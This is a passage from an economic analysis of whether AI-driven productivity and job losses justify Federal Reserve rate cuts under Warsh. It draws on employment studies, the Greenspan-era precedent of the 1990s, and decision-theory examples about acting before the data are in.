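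The evidence for the third is stronger. The largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending by $500 billion from its 2026 level, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). But this demand for capital could disappear. When the *Financial Times* and the Clark Center surveyed macroeconomists again at the end of November, respondents named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, though the most common forecast was that the recession would begin in 2029 or later.

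Yardeni Research also warned that if the Fed cut anyway, leaving the policy rate below a rising r*, cheap credit could feed speculation and lead to a financial crisis. Bond investors might also push up long-term rates, as the firm says they have done when the Fed has eased since 2024. The firm expected the 10-year Treasury yield to stay above 4 percent. If it did, a cut that Warsh justified by AI would do little for home buyers.

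## If AI costs jobs: another route to lower rates

AI could also lead the Fed to cut interest rates by putting people out of work. This is easy to confuse with Warsh's argument, which also ends in a cut, but it rests on the Fed's employment goal rather than on lower inflation. It could justify a cut even without an economic boom.

### How job losses could justify a cut

Suppose AI lifts productivity growth to 3 percent a year, but customers buy only 2 percent more goods and services each year. Firms then need about 1 percent fewer hours of work each year. If they respond by employing fewer people, and the labour force stays the same size, the unemployment rate rises by about a percentage point a year. The Fed can cut rates to encourage spending until it matches what the economy can produce.

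Job losses can weaken spending. If the wages that companies save go to shareholders, who spend less of each dollar than workers do, total spending falls. Restaurants and shops then lose customers and may lay off staff too. Spending need not fall if companies invest the money or lower their prices. In 2026, AI investment was adding to demand.

When supply grows faster than spending, inflation falls and unemployment rises, so Warsh's argument and the employment argument both support a rate cut. But Warsh promised a boom with rising pay, which would give the Fed no employment reason to cut. AI could also eliminate jobs without lowering inflation much. For example, a company that replaced its call centre with a slightly cheaper chatbot would put people out of work but barely reduce its costs.

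### Cyclical and structural unemployment

Economists call unemployment cyclical when it comes from weak spending. A hotel that loses guests in a recession lays off a cook, and can hire her back when the guests return. Lower interest rates can bring the guests back sooner.

Unemployment is structural when people looking for work lack the skills employers want or live too far from the jobs. A rate cut may persuade a developer to build flats, but the developer needs electricians, and a translator who has lost her job to AI cannot wire a building without training.

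Cyclical unemployment can become structural. A cook who stays out of work for years, for example, may lose her skills and contacts. When employers are desperate for staff, they sometimes train people they would otherwise turn away. Rate cuts can therefore reduce structural unemployment a little, but at the risk of higher inflation.

Cook applied this distinction to AI in her speech of 24 February 2026. She thought old jobs might disappear before new ones appeared, so that unemployment rose for a time and some people stopped looking for work, even though economic growth could stay strong. In such a productivity boom, she said, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack", meaning unused capacity that extra spending could put to work. The Fed might then be unable to reduce unemployment without adding to inflation, and would have to choose between its two goals. She suggested that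 education and workforce policies might suit the problem better because governments can aim them at the people affected.

Cook's warning weakens the employment case for a rate cut, but it doesn't show that unemployment from AI would be structural. An economy can grow strongly and still have slack. If productivity grew by 4 percent and output by 3 percent, growth would look excellent while firms cut jobs for lack of customers. Cook said only that higher unemployment "may not" mean slack, and she thought it was too early to know what the transition would look like.

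### If the Fed mistakes one for the other

In a hypothetical example, inflation is 2 percent, and the Fed believes the economy can sustain 4 percent unemployment without pushing inflation up. AI then replaces many office workers, and unemployment rises to 6 percent. Spending is strong, and employers have plenty of vacancies for nurses and electricians, but few of the office workers can fill them. The sustainable unemployment rate has therefore also risen to 6 percent, although the Fed doesn't know this.

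By a common rule of thumb, each percentage point of unemployment above the sustainable rate corresponds to an output gap of about minus 2 percent. The Fed therefore estimates a gap of minus 4 percent when the true gap is zero. Under the Taylor rule, that error lowers the prescribed policy rate by 2 points. With r* at 1.1 percent, the rule prescribes a rate of 1.1 percent, close to what Trump wanted, instead of 3.1 percent.

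The Fed cuts, and spending rises. Firms compete harder for nurses and electricians, and they take on some office workers who need a lot of help. Unemployment falls to 5 percent. Suppose that each point below the sustainable rate adds half a point to inflation every year:

| Year | Unemployment | Sustainable rate, as the Fed sees it | Sustainable rate, in fact | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 6% | 4% | 6% | 2.0% |
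| 1 | 5% | 4% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 6% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | 6% | 3.5% |

Rising inflation should alert the Fed to its mistake. But officials who still think unemployment is a point too high may blame tariffs or oil for the inflation and wait to act. If they wait three years, then under the same assumptions, unemployment would have to be 7 percent for another three years to bring inflation back to 2 percent.

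The Fed could also make the opposite mistake. If the office workers were unemployed because customers had stopped spending, but the Fed thought they needed retraining, it would leave them out of work needlessly.

Vacancies and pay can help officials distinguish weak spending from a mismatch of skills. When spending is weak, vacancies fall in most occupations and pay growth slows. When skills are mismatched, some employers can't fill jobs and raise pay, even as unemployment rises. The US signs in 2026 were mixed. Pay for specialist construction trades was picking up, as Cook reported in July, but overall wage growth was slowing.

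### AI and employment in 2026

US unemployment stayed just above 4 percent in the first half of 2026, so neither kind of unemployment was high. In February, Cook nevertheless saw early signs of a transition. Employers wanted fewer coders, and unemployment among recent graduates had risen over several years. Barr said the same month that the job market had slowed through the summer of 2025 but was stabilising.

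Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed US evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they updated in August. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

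They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

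The 19 percent gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap also widens when someone who would have become a junior programmer takes a less exposed job instead, because this lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 was only about 2 percent below its November 2022 level.

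Even a large shortfall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs would hardly move the national unemployment rate. If these workers would normally make up 3 percent of the labour force, a 19 percent shortfall is about 0.6 percent of it. If half of those people find other work and the rest keep looking, the unemployment rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points. People who return to college or stop looking are not counted as unemployed.

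Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. The finding of no widespread losses has a weakness too, because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and employment at those firms grew faster than national employment.

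Several details point to AI. The fall in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work. The gap also remained when the economists accounted for how strongly higher interest rates affect each occupation, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. If high rates did not cause the gap, the Fed may not be able to close it by cutting them.

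A French study found a similar pattern but a different mechanism. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France in October 2026, combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. The records ran from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model rated each occupation's exposure, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact that the work requires. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the changes since November 2022 for people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts:

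| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The fall in hiring amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations. But fewer people were leaving, so firms had fewer posts to refill. For example, an employer that used to lose 100 young workers a year and hire 100 would now lose 77 and hire 72. Its young workforce would shrink by 5 a year, instead of the 28 it would have lost if departures had not fallen. This helps explain why total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Graduates looking for a first job at that employer would still have 28 fewer openings a year.

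Evidence that AI is costing jobs is weaker in Canada. In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). An earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not a job was exposed to AI. They warned that the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the United States might explain recent trends.

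The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. They were having more trouble finding jobs, but were not losing or leaving them more often than other workers. This resembles the US pattern. But the bank measured the increase from 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can hardly explain all of it.

Together, these studies make it plausible that AI is reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, most clearly in the United States. None of them justifies a rate cut in 2026 on employment grounds, because the national unemployment rate was low and the affected group was small. A cut would also mostly affect other parts of the economy, by encouraging people to buy houses and cars when inflation was already too high.

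### Warsh and the lump of labour

When Senator Moreno asked about entry-level office work, Warsh said he was more certain that AI would raise output than he was about its effect on jobs. The Fed now has a task force on productivity and jobs. Warsh argues that fears of lasting mass unemployment rest on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people.

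The belief is mistaken because cheaper production can create more demand. Suppose 100 programmers write a company's software and AI halves the labour each program needs. If customers order twice as many programs at the lower price, the company still needs 100 programmers. It needs 150 if orders triple, but only 60 if they rise by 20 percent. The customers may then spend what they save on something else, which creates work in other industries.

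Economic history supports Warsh's long-run view. Cook noted that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. Over a few years the outcome is less certain. The French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes how AI replaces some workers but also increases demand for labour by raising productivity. Empirical studies cannot yet determine the net effect, because firms adopted AI too recently and still use it only modestly.

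The main objection to Warsh's appeal is that the new jobs could take a long time to arrive. Cook's figure covers more than 80 years, which is longer than a person's career. Even a delay of a few years could raise unemployment a great deal. If AI eliminates 1 percent of jobs each year and the people who held them take six months, on average, to find new ones, about 0.5 percent of workers will be unemployed because of AI at any time. If they take three years, the share will be about 3 percent, even though all of them eventually find work.

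An increase of that size would take US unemployment above 7 percent, and the Fed would face intense pressure to cut rates. Lower rates would help people find new jobs sooner only to the extent that employers weren't hiring because they had too few customers.

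## The 1990s precedent: Alan Greenspan and the internet boom

The main historical evidence for Warsh's argument comes from Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006 and died in June 2026. In 1996 he persuaded the FOMC not to raise interest rates because he suspected that computers had made the economy more productive than official figures showed, and he was right. Warsh told Sadi Khan that the result was "a stronger economy" and "more stable prices", Crypto News Navigator reported. Bessent wrote in January 2026 that Trump wanted a Fed chair with "an open, Greenspan-like mind" (Wiseman, 2026, *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*).

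This account is accurate about 1996 but leaves out 1999 and 2000, when Greenspan still believed in the productivity boom and raised rates to 6.5 percent.

### The decision of September 1996

Greenspan's Fed raised the policy rate from 3 percent to 6 percent between February 1994 and early 1995 to head off inflation. When forecasts then pointed to a sharp slowdown, it cut the rate in three steps to 5.25 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

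The slowdown did not last, and unemployment fell to 5.1 percent by August 1996. Fed staff thought inflation would rise if unemployment stayed below about 5.5 to 6 percent, and wages were already growing faster. Most of the regional bank presidents doubted that the economy had changed much. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, called a rate increase at the September meeting "virtually certain".

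Instead, the committee voted 11 to 1 on 24 September to leave the rate unchanged. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) show that the decision rested less on faith than it later seemed. Members generally thought inflation was more likely to rise than to fall. A few of those who voted to hold could have accepted a small increase, and the committee kept a formal bias towards raising rates. Most wanted to wait for more information, partly because they expected any rise in inflation to be small and gradual.

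Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, cast the only dissenting vote. He argued that long periods of tight labour markets had eventually led to higher inflation, so the Fed should act promptly. Warsh cites the episode in support of acting early, although in 1996 it was Stern who wanted to act on a forecast, while Greenspan's majority wanted to wait.

### Greenspan's evidence

Greenspan had suspected a change since December 1992, when he told colleagues that better software was at last making companies' computers useful. In December 1995 he said the main reason the productivity statistics did not show this was that "the data are lousy". He also called his view a hypothesis that might take five to ten years to confirm. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) reproduces these remarks from the committee's transcripts.

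Part of Greenspan's case came from executives. Retailers were using computers to hold less stock in warehouses, and trucking companies were using GPS to avoid driving empty trucks, according to Daly, the San Francisco Fed president, who began her career there at the time. Greenspan also had a statistical argument that did not depend on what companies said about themselves.

The argument started from profit margins, which were high. If pay rises by 4 percent a year and productivity grows by only 0.4 percent, unit labour costs rise by 3.6 percent. With prices rising by only 2.5 percent, margins should shrink. But if productivity was really growing by 2.5 percent, unit labour costs were rising by only 1.5 percent, more slowly than prices, which would explain the high margins.

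The figures for separate industries suggested where the error came from. Productivity was growing quickly in manufacturing, but had supposedly been falling for years in unincorporated businesses, which were mostly services. Greenspan later told colleagues that measured productivity in law, medicine and business services had dropped by about 2 percent a year since the late 1970s. At that rate, a lawyer's hourly output would have fallen by a third over 20 years, even as computers replaced typewriters.

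Faulty price data were the likely cause. Statisticians know roughly what a law firm earns, and they estimate its output by removing the effect of higher fees. If revenue rises by 5 percent and they think fees rose by 5 percent, they record no extra output, but if fees for the same work rose by only 3 percent, the firm produced about 2 percent more. This mistake makes productivity growth look too low and inflation look too high. At Greenspan's request, the Fed economists Slifman and Corrado examined the problem sector by sector. They completed their report, *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs*, in November 1996, and Greenspan later called it his key evidence against colleagues who wanted an immediate interest rate increase.

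Greenspan also thought that workers who feared new technology would make their skills obsolete were asking for smaller raises, which explained why low unemployment was not pushing up pay more. This fear could hold down costs even without a productivity boom, but only while it lasted. By early 1999 he thought the fear had, if anything, eased.

Later data supported Greenspan on productivity. The first estimates had shown productivity growth slowing from 3.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. The revised figures show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent over the same period.

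### The economy from 1995 to 2000

In the table below, core inflation (consumer price index) and unemployment are yearly averages, and the policy rate is the year-end level. The last column is the policy rate minus core inflation.

| Year | Productivity growth (%) | Core inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) | Policy rate (%) | Rate after inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6 (year to third quarter) | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.50 | 2.5 |
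| 1996 | 2.5 (year to third quarter) | 2.7 | 5.4 | 5.25 | 2.6 |
| 1997 | 3.2 (nonfinancial corporations) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.50 | 3.1 |
| 1998 | 3.8 (nonfinancial corporations) | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| 1999 | up to 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.50 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 3.5 (Fed staff's estimate of the trend) | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.50 | 4.1 |

The productivity column mixes several measures, so it shows the overall acceleration better than year-to-year changes. The 1997 and 1998 figures are the ones the Fed had at the time. They cover only corporations and exclude the unincorporated businesses that lowered the total. The 1999 peak comes from *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, an essay by Karl Smith for CSIS, a Washington research centre.

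Unemployment fell well below the level Fed staff had considered safe, and core inflation kept falling for three years too. Warsh and Bessent have this part of the record in mind.

### From patience to 6.5 percent

The committee held the rate at 5.25 percent for only six more months. In March 1997 it raised the rate by a quarter point because strong demand was increasing the risk of inflation. It cut rates in late 1998, but Musalem attributes the cuts to a chain of financial crises in Asia, Russia and Brazil and the collapse of the American hedge fund LTCM, not to higher productivity.

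Meanwhile, Greenspan's view of the boom was changing. In June 1998 he described what he called a virtuous circle, in which faster productivity growth raised expected profits, which raised share prices, which made shareholders spend more. But spending could rise immediately, while the extra output arrived gradually. In May 1999 Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, used this reasoning to call for a rate increase. He thought the productivity gains were real and expected people to borrow against their future incomes before the economy could supply the goods.

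Greenspan resisted at that meeting, but the committee began raising rates in June and had taken the policy rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent by May 2000. At the May meeting, Fed staff put first-quarter productivity growth at 1.5 percent, and Greenspan said, "I don't believe that estimate for a fraction of a second." His distrust of the official figures had been a reason not to raise rates in 1996, but now he cited accelerating productivity as a reason not to worry about raising them quickly. The committee approved a half-point increase.

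Economists disagree about whether the Fed needed to raise rates as far as it did. In *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) points out that core PCE inflation rose by about half a percentage point in the year after May 1999. It kept rising at a similar pace until the 2001 recession was well under way. Anderson and Kliesen are more critical of the increases, and describe the committee in mid-2000 as fighting "an inflation not yet in evidence". Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, warned colleagues that June that they might already have raised rates enough. Even on this reading, the Fed's error was to raise rates too far, and nobody on the committee had proposed cutting them in response to fast productivity growth.

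Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, quoted by Wiseman, complains that Warsh and Bessent discuss only the Greenspan of 1995 and 1996 and "overlook the hawkish 1999/2000 variant".

### How far 2026 resembles 1996

Greenspan's 1996 decision supports only the weaker version of Warsh's argument, the case against raising rates. Krugman says Greenspan did not cut rates during the boom, except in the emergency of 1998. The closest equivalent to the 1996 decision in April 2026 would have been to hold the policy rate at 3.50 to 3.75 percent while signalling that the next move was more likely to be up. That signal would have been roughly the opposite of the easing bias that three regional bank presidents objected to that month.

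Interest rates were also much higher in the 1990s. The Fed kept the policy rate above 5 percent as core inflation fell from about 3 percent towards 2 percent, so the after-inflation rate rose above 3 percent. Under Warsh's third premise, the Fed should have cut rates to prevent this. Greenspan's committee instead accepted the extra restraint and let it push inflation lower, an approach that Musalem says became known as "opportunistic disinflation". In April 2026, with core PCE inflation at about 3 percent, the after-inflation rate was about 0.6 percent. The St. Louis Fed cautions that the neutral rate was probably higher in the 1990s, so the gap between the two periods overstates how much tighter policy was then. But 0.6 percent was still below the committee's estimate of the neutral rate in 2026.

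Greenspan had an advantage that Warsh lacks, because core inflation was already falling in 1996. The price data therefore supported his theory even when the productivity data did not. If he was wrong, inflation would rise from a low level and the Fed could respond. Paulson thinks the committee's patience worked, but says it could be patient because the Fed had earned the public's trust under Paul Volcker, who brought down the high inflation of the 1970s. In 2026, after years of above-target inflation, she would give more weight to the risk of overheating.

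Greenspan's argument from profits does not apply in 2026 either. In 1996 wage growth was accelerating and inflation was not, yet profits stayed high, and unmeasured productivity gains were the natural explanation. In 2026 prices were rising much faster than unit labour costs. That is enough to explain high profits, so the Fed can infer little from them about whether AI has raised productivity by more than the statistics show.

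### Help from the rest of the world

Productivity was not the only thing holding down inflation in the 1990s, and most of the other forces had reversed by 2026:

- **Imports.** Countries were lowering trade barriers, and a rising dollar made foreign goods cheaper for Americans. A recession in Asia then cut the price of raw materials. In 2026 tariffs were adding to inflation, and the war with Iran had raised the price of oil.
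- **The government budget.** Deficits shrank in the 1990s and turned into surpluses, so the government was adding less to demand. In 2026 it was running large deficits, and the Congressional Budget Office expected federal debt to reach 120 percent of GDP by 2035.
- **Workers.** The large baby boom generation was entering its peak working years and more women were taking jobs, according to Axios' *Why the AI economy might not be 1990s redux* (2025). Immigration was also rising. In 2026 the labour force had almost stopped growing.

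It is hard to say how much of the low inflation of the 1990s came from computers and how much from these other forces. If a good part of it was luck, a productivity boom of the same size would do less to hold down prices in 2026. A slow-growing labour force supplies less output, but it also earns and spends less, which offsets some of the upward pressure on prices.

### Whether 2026 is more like 1995 or 1999

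In May 2026, Goolsbee accepted the comparison with the 1990s but asked which year to use, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). In 1995 few people had noticed the productivity boom, so people had not started spending in anticipation of it. By 1999 it was widely discussed, and share prices and investment had soared. The year matters because only a surprise boom leaves room for lower rates, as in his bank's simulations.

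Judging by AI shares and investment, expectations in 2026 were closer to those of 1999, but productivity growth was closer to that of 1996. Furman noted in February that productivity had grown by 1.9 percent over the latest year, compared with 3.9 percent in the year before Greenspan's speech of May 1999. Even after revisions, the yearly rate stayed well below 3.9 percent through the third quarter of 2026. This combination was worse for the Fed than that of either earlier year, because people were already spending as if the boom had arrived, while the economy was not yet producing enough to match.

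### The crash

When the internet boom ended, the Nasdaq share index, which was full of technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. The economy went into recession in 2001, and the Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent within a year.

Greenspan warned of "irrational exuberance" in the stock market in December 1996. According to a June 2026 Fortune article, he never again tried to restrain speculation. But the transcripts show that in February 2000, when the boom was nearly over, he told the committee that the extra spending caused by rising share prices "has to be eliminated". He proposed a quarter-point rate increase and did not want a larger one because he feared it might "crack" the market.

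Alan Blinder, Greenspan's former vice chair, told Fortune that the AI boom has "some eerie parallels" with the 1990s internet boom. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* warns that Warsh, like Greenspan, could be right about the economy and wrong about financial stability. Yardeni Research also warned that a rate cut based on AI productivity gains could add to the risk of financial instability.

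In the CSIS essay, Smith emphasises the boom's lasting benefits. Productivity grew by an average of 3.15 percent a year from 1996 to 2003, through the crash and the recession. He estimates that the economy was 14 percent larger in 2003 than it would have been without the surge in productivity. Companies kept the computers and the better ways of working even though investors lost fortunes.

### The lesson that defenders draw

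Smith takes Greenspan's best moment in office as evidence that economic data describe the past and can miss a change in how much the economy can produce. Good central bankers, Smith writes, need "eyes" as well as "trendlines." Greenspan did not cut the expansion short just because unemployment had fallen below the models' estimate of its natural rate.

The 1990s support him on this. Fed staff considered 5.5 percent the lowest safe unemployment rate. If the Fed had kept unemployment there instead of letting it fall to 4 percent by 2000, roughly 2 million more people would have been out of work, in a labour force of about 140 million. The staff were also slow to correct their estimate of trend productivity growth. It was still about 1.5 percent in mid-1998, and they had doubled it by February 2000.

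But the Fed can distrust old estimates without knowing whether they are too high or too low. Musalem points out that policymakers in the 1970s overestimated productivity growth and blamed inflation on oil shocks, and that these mistakes allowed inflation to take hold. In 1996, Greenspan had specific reasons to think that productivity growth was being underestimated, including falling core inflation and industry figures that could not be right. Daly, who admires his method, says he succeeded by finding "the right data" and resolving inconsistencies in it. She also says that "none of this is a playbook" for AI.

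Smith acknowledges that the problem in 2026 was inflation stuck above target, not record-low unemployment. He argues that the statistics miss much of AI's benefit because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling very quickly. If so, true inflation is lower than measured inflation, as Greenspan argued in the 1990s. But if households spent 1 percent of their budgets on AI and statisticians missed a price fall of 50 percent a year, measured inflation would be only half a percentage point too high, and true core inflation would still have been about 2.5 percent in April 2026.

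Defenders also worry that higher rates could prevent the boom. Fortune (2026) asked in August how much of the 1990s boom America would have missed if the Fed had kept raising rates, and cited research by Patrick Moran and Albert Queralto showing that monetary policy can affect how much firms invest in new technology. Musalem replies that cutting rates for this reason "requires a lot of faith" in the technology and in the Fed's influence over it. There is little sign from the 1990s that moderate increases would have stopped the boom. In August 2000, with the policy rate at 6.5 percent, Fed staff saw few signs that higher long-term rates had reduced demand for equipment and software.

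## Fourth premise: the Fed should act before the data are in

In 1996 Greenspan declined to raise rates even though the statistics did not yet show the productivity gains from the computer boom. Warsh would go further and have the Fed lower rates based on a forecast. Even if he is right about productivity, inflation and the neutral rate, the Fed still has to decide how much evidence it needs before cutting.

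### The case for acting early

Official productivity figures cannot give timely proof of a boom. Suppose AI adds a percentage point to productivity growth from January 2027, and growth in a typical year misses its trend by 1.5 points, which is plausible for a series that has swung between minus 2 and 7 percent. Averaging over several years shrinks the typical miss to 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of years. Statisticians usually want an effect to be about twice its typical error, so the error has to fall to half a point:

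1.5 ÷ √9 = 0.5

That takes nine years of data, and a rate cut then takes up to another year to affect the economy, so a Fed that waited for proof from the productivity figures would probably miss most of the boom. Nobody proposes waiting that long, since officials also watch inflation, pay and profits.

If Warsh's other premises hold, rates would be too high while the Fed waited for the data. Inflation would drift below target, and firms would hire fewer people than the economy could employ, as they would have in the 1990s if the Fed had followed its staff's estimate of how low unemployment could safely fall.

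The early figures may also be too low, because firms have to retrain staff and rebuild processes before they benefit from AI. Musalem, the St. Louis Fed president, cites research on this "J-curve", in which measured productivity is too low at first and may later be too high. This supports Warsh's complaint about the early data, but it also means the first strong figures could exaggerate the boom.

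The Fed also takes a risk if it holds its rate because the data show no AI effect, since it is then assuming that none is on the way.

### The case for waiting

Musalem made the fullest case against an early cut in a speech in Reykjavík on 28 May 2026. He takes part in FOMC meetings but had no vote that year, according to investingLive's *St. Louis Fed Pres. Alberto Musalem is speaking and says* (2026). He called himself "an AI and productivity optimist", but his staff put the probability of a high-growth period at 25 percent. He described that as "much lower than a coin flip" and wanted stronger evidence before changing policy.

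His argument depends on timing, because AI spending raises demand now, while the extra supply may come later. If the Fed restrains demand now, it can cut rates if the productivity gains arrive, and it will have kept inflation from getting worse if they don't. If it instead tolerates high inflation while it waits for AI, people may stop believing that inflation will return to target, which could make inflation higher later whether or not the gains arrive.

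Musalem warned that long-term rates could then rise and discourage investment, including the investment in AI that a cut was supposed to help.

He says less about the harm waiting can do. High interest rates that prove unnecessary still put people out of work, and cutting rates later doesn't give them back the months they lost. He was prepared to change his mind once it was clear that productivity was pushing inflation down to target, but establishing why inflation is falling is hard, as it was in the 1990s. Daly, also an optimist, told Axios that she saw "green shoots" but wanted more evidence that the gains would last.

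### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose the Fed has to choose between cutting now and waiting two years. The figures below are invented units of economic harm, such as lost jobs and unwanted inflation:

| | Gains arrive | Gains do not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fed cuts now | 0 | 6 |
| Fed waits | 3 | 0 |

If the gains have a 25 percent chance of arriving, cutting has an expected cost of 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, and waiting has an expected cost of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The Fed should wait. Cutting becomes the better choice only when the odds rise above two-thirds:

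break-even odds = cost of a mistaken cut ÷ (cost of a mistaken cut + cost of a mistaken wait)

The answer changes with how hard each mistake is to undo:

| Situation | Mistaken cut | Mistaken wait | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed quickly reverses a mistaken cut | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| The Fed reverses it slowly | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| People come to expect high inflation | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| The Fed quickly reverses a mistaken cut, but waiting leaves people out of work long enough to lose their skills | 2 | 6 | 25% |

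In 2026 the third situation was a serious risk, because inflation had already been above target for five years. Reversing a cut would also be politically harder than making one. The economist John Cochrane points out that federal debt exceeds a year's GDP, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates adds about 1 percent of GDP to the deficit (Cochrane (2026), in *How to Protect the Economy from the Ghosts of 1979*). The deficit would rise by the full amount only as old debt came due, but neither Congress nor a president who wants low rates would welcome the increase.

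The example is also too favorable to Warsh because it assumes that an early cut does no harm whenever the gains arrive. The gains leave room for a cut only if they lower inflation without raising the neutral rate by as much. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of arriving and, if they do, an even chance of leaving room for a cut. The chance that there is room for a cut is then 30 percent. With a break-even point of two-thirds, an early cut would not be justified even if the gains were certain to arrive, because that chance would rise only to 50 percent.

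The example is unfair to him in another respect, because it ignores the Fed's option of making a small cut. Suppose the gains would justify a one-point cut, and the harm grows with the square of the Fed's error, so doubling the error quadruples the harm. If the gains have a 25 percent chance of arriving, the best choice is a quarter-point cut. If setting rates too low does twice as much harm as setting them too high, the best cut is about 0.14 points, smaller than the Fed's usual quarter-point step. A probability well below 50 percent can therefore justify a slightly lower rate than the Fed would otherwise choose, but not a cut close to the size Trump wanted.

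### The 1970s: too much faith in potential output

American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, and policymakers took years to notice. If they assumed potential output was still growing by 4 percent a year when it was growing by 2.5 percent, after four years they would have overestimated its level by about 6 percent. Under the Taylor rule, a 6-point error in the output gap lowers the prescribed policy rate by 3 percentage points.

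Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, later reconstructed the estimates that officials had at the time. They believed the economy was running far below its potential, but revised figures showed a much smaller shortfall. He found that a Taylor rule using the original estimates would have produced interest rates close to those the Fed set. On this account, the Fed's main problem was bad information about supply, and following the rule would have led to the same mistake.

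Correcting it took a severe recession under Paul Volcker. Musalem adds that interest rates stayed high long after inflation began to fall, because the public no longer trusted the Fed.

The 1970s episode shows how much damage a central bank can do by assuming supply that doesn't exist. It is little evidence of whether AI will raise productivity, because officials then were extrapolating an old trend, while Warsh expects the trend to change. It also supports part of his case, since officials who relied on past data were slow to see that the trend had changed, as they were again in the 1990s.

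### 2021: "transitory" inflation

In 2021 the Fed judged that the inflation following the pandemic would be temporary. Annual consumer price inflation rose from 2.6 percent in March to 7 percent in December. The Fed kept its policy rate near zero until March 2022, and inflation peaked at about 9 percent that June.

Kedia of the Cato Institute considers this a warning for Warsh, because the committee adopted a forecast and built its policy around it. Warsh made a similar criticism at his hearing. He called the episode a "fatal policy error" and said that officials who announce forecasts "hold onto those forecasts longer than they should", according to Rev's transcript. But before his nomination he had spent months publicly forecasting that AI would lower inflation, which exposed him to the same temptation to hold onto a forecast too long.

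Warsh's forecast resembles the 2021 forecast more than the error of the 1970s, because both forecasts rely on supply improving soon enough to bring inflation down. The 2021 episode is evidence against relying on forecasts that inflation will go away without higher rates, and against being slow to abandon them. It does not simply support waiting for data, though, because a Fed that had acted early on a forecast of high inflation would have done better than one that waited for inflation to prove persistent.

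Hetzel also points out that the pandemic lowered potential output while the Fed was stimulating demand, whereas AI should raise it. Even a disappointing AI boom would probably leave the economy able to produce somewhat more. A mistaken rate cut based on AI would therefore probably do less damage than the Fed's 2021 policy, unless the cut was very large or the public had already lost patience.

### Rules against judgement

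Kedia proposes instead that the Fed publish a formula that ties the policy rate to inflation, employment and perhaps other data. The formula would lower the rate if AI lowered inflation and leave it unchanged if AI did not, so nobody at the Fed would have to forecast "OpenAI's or Anthropic's product roadmap".

Under the Taylor rule, for example, the prescribed interest rate falls by 0.15 percentage points for every 0.1 point that AI lowers inflation, whether or not anyone believes in a productivity boom.

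A rule makes sense because the productivity forecasts Kedia cites range from an effect too small to matter for interest rates to one that could transform them. He also finds Warsh's programme inconsistent. Shrinking the balance sheet, giving less forward guidance and narrowing the Fed's mission would limit officials' discretion, while cutting rates on a hunch about AI would expand it.

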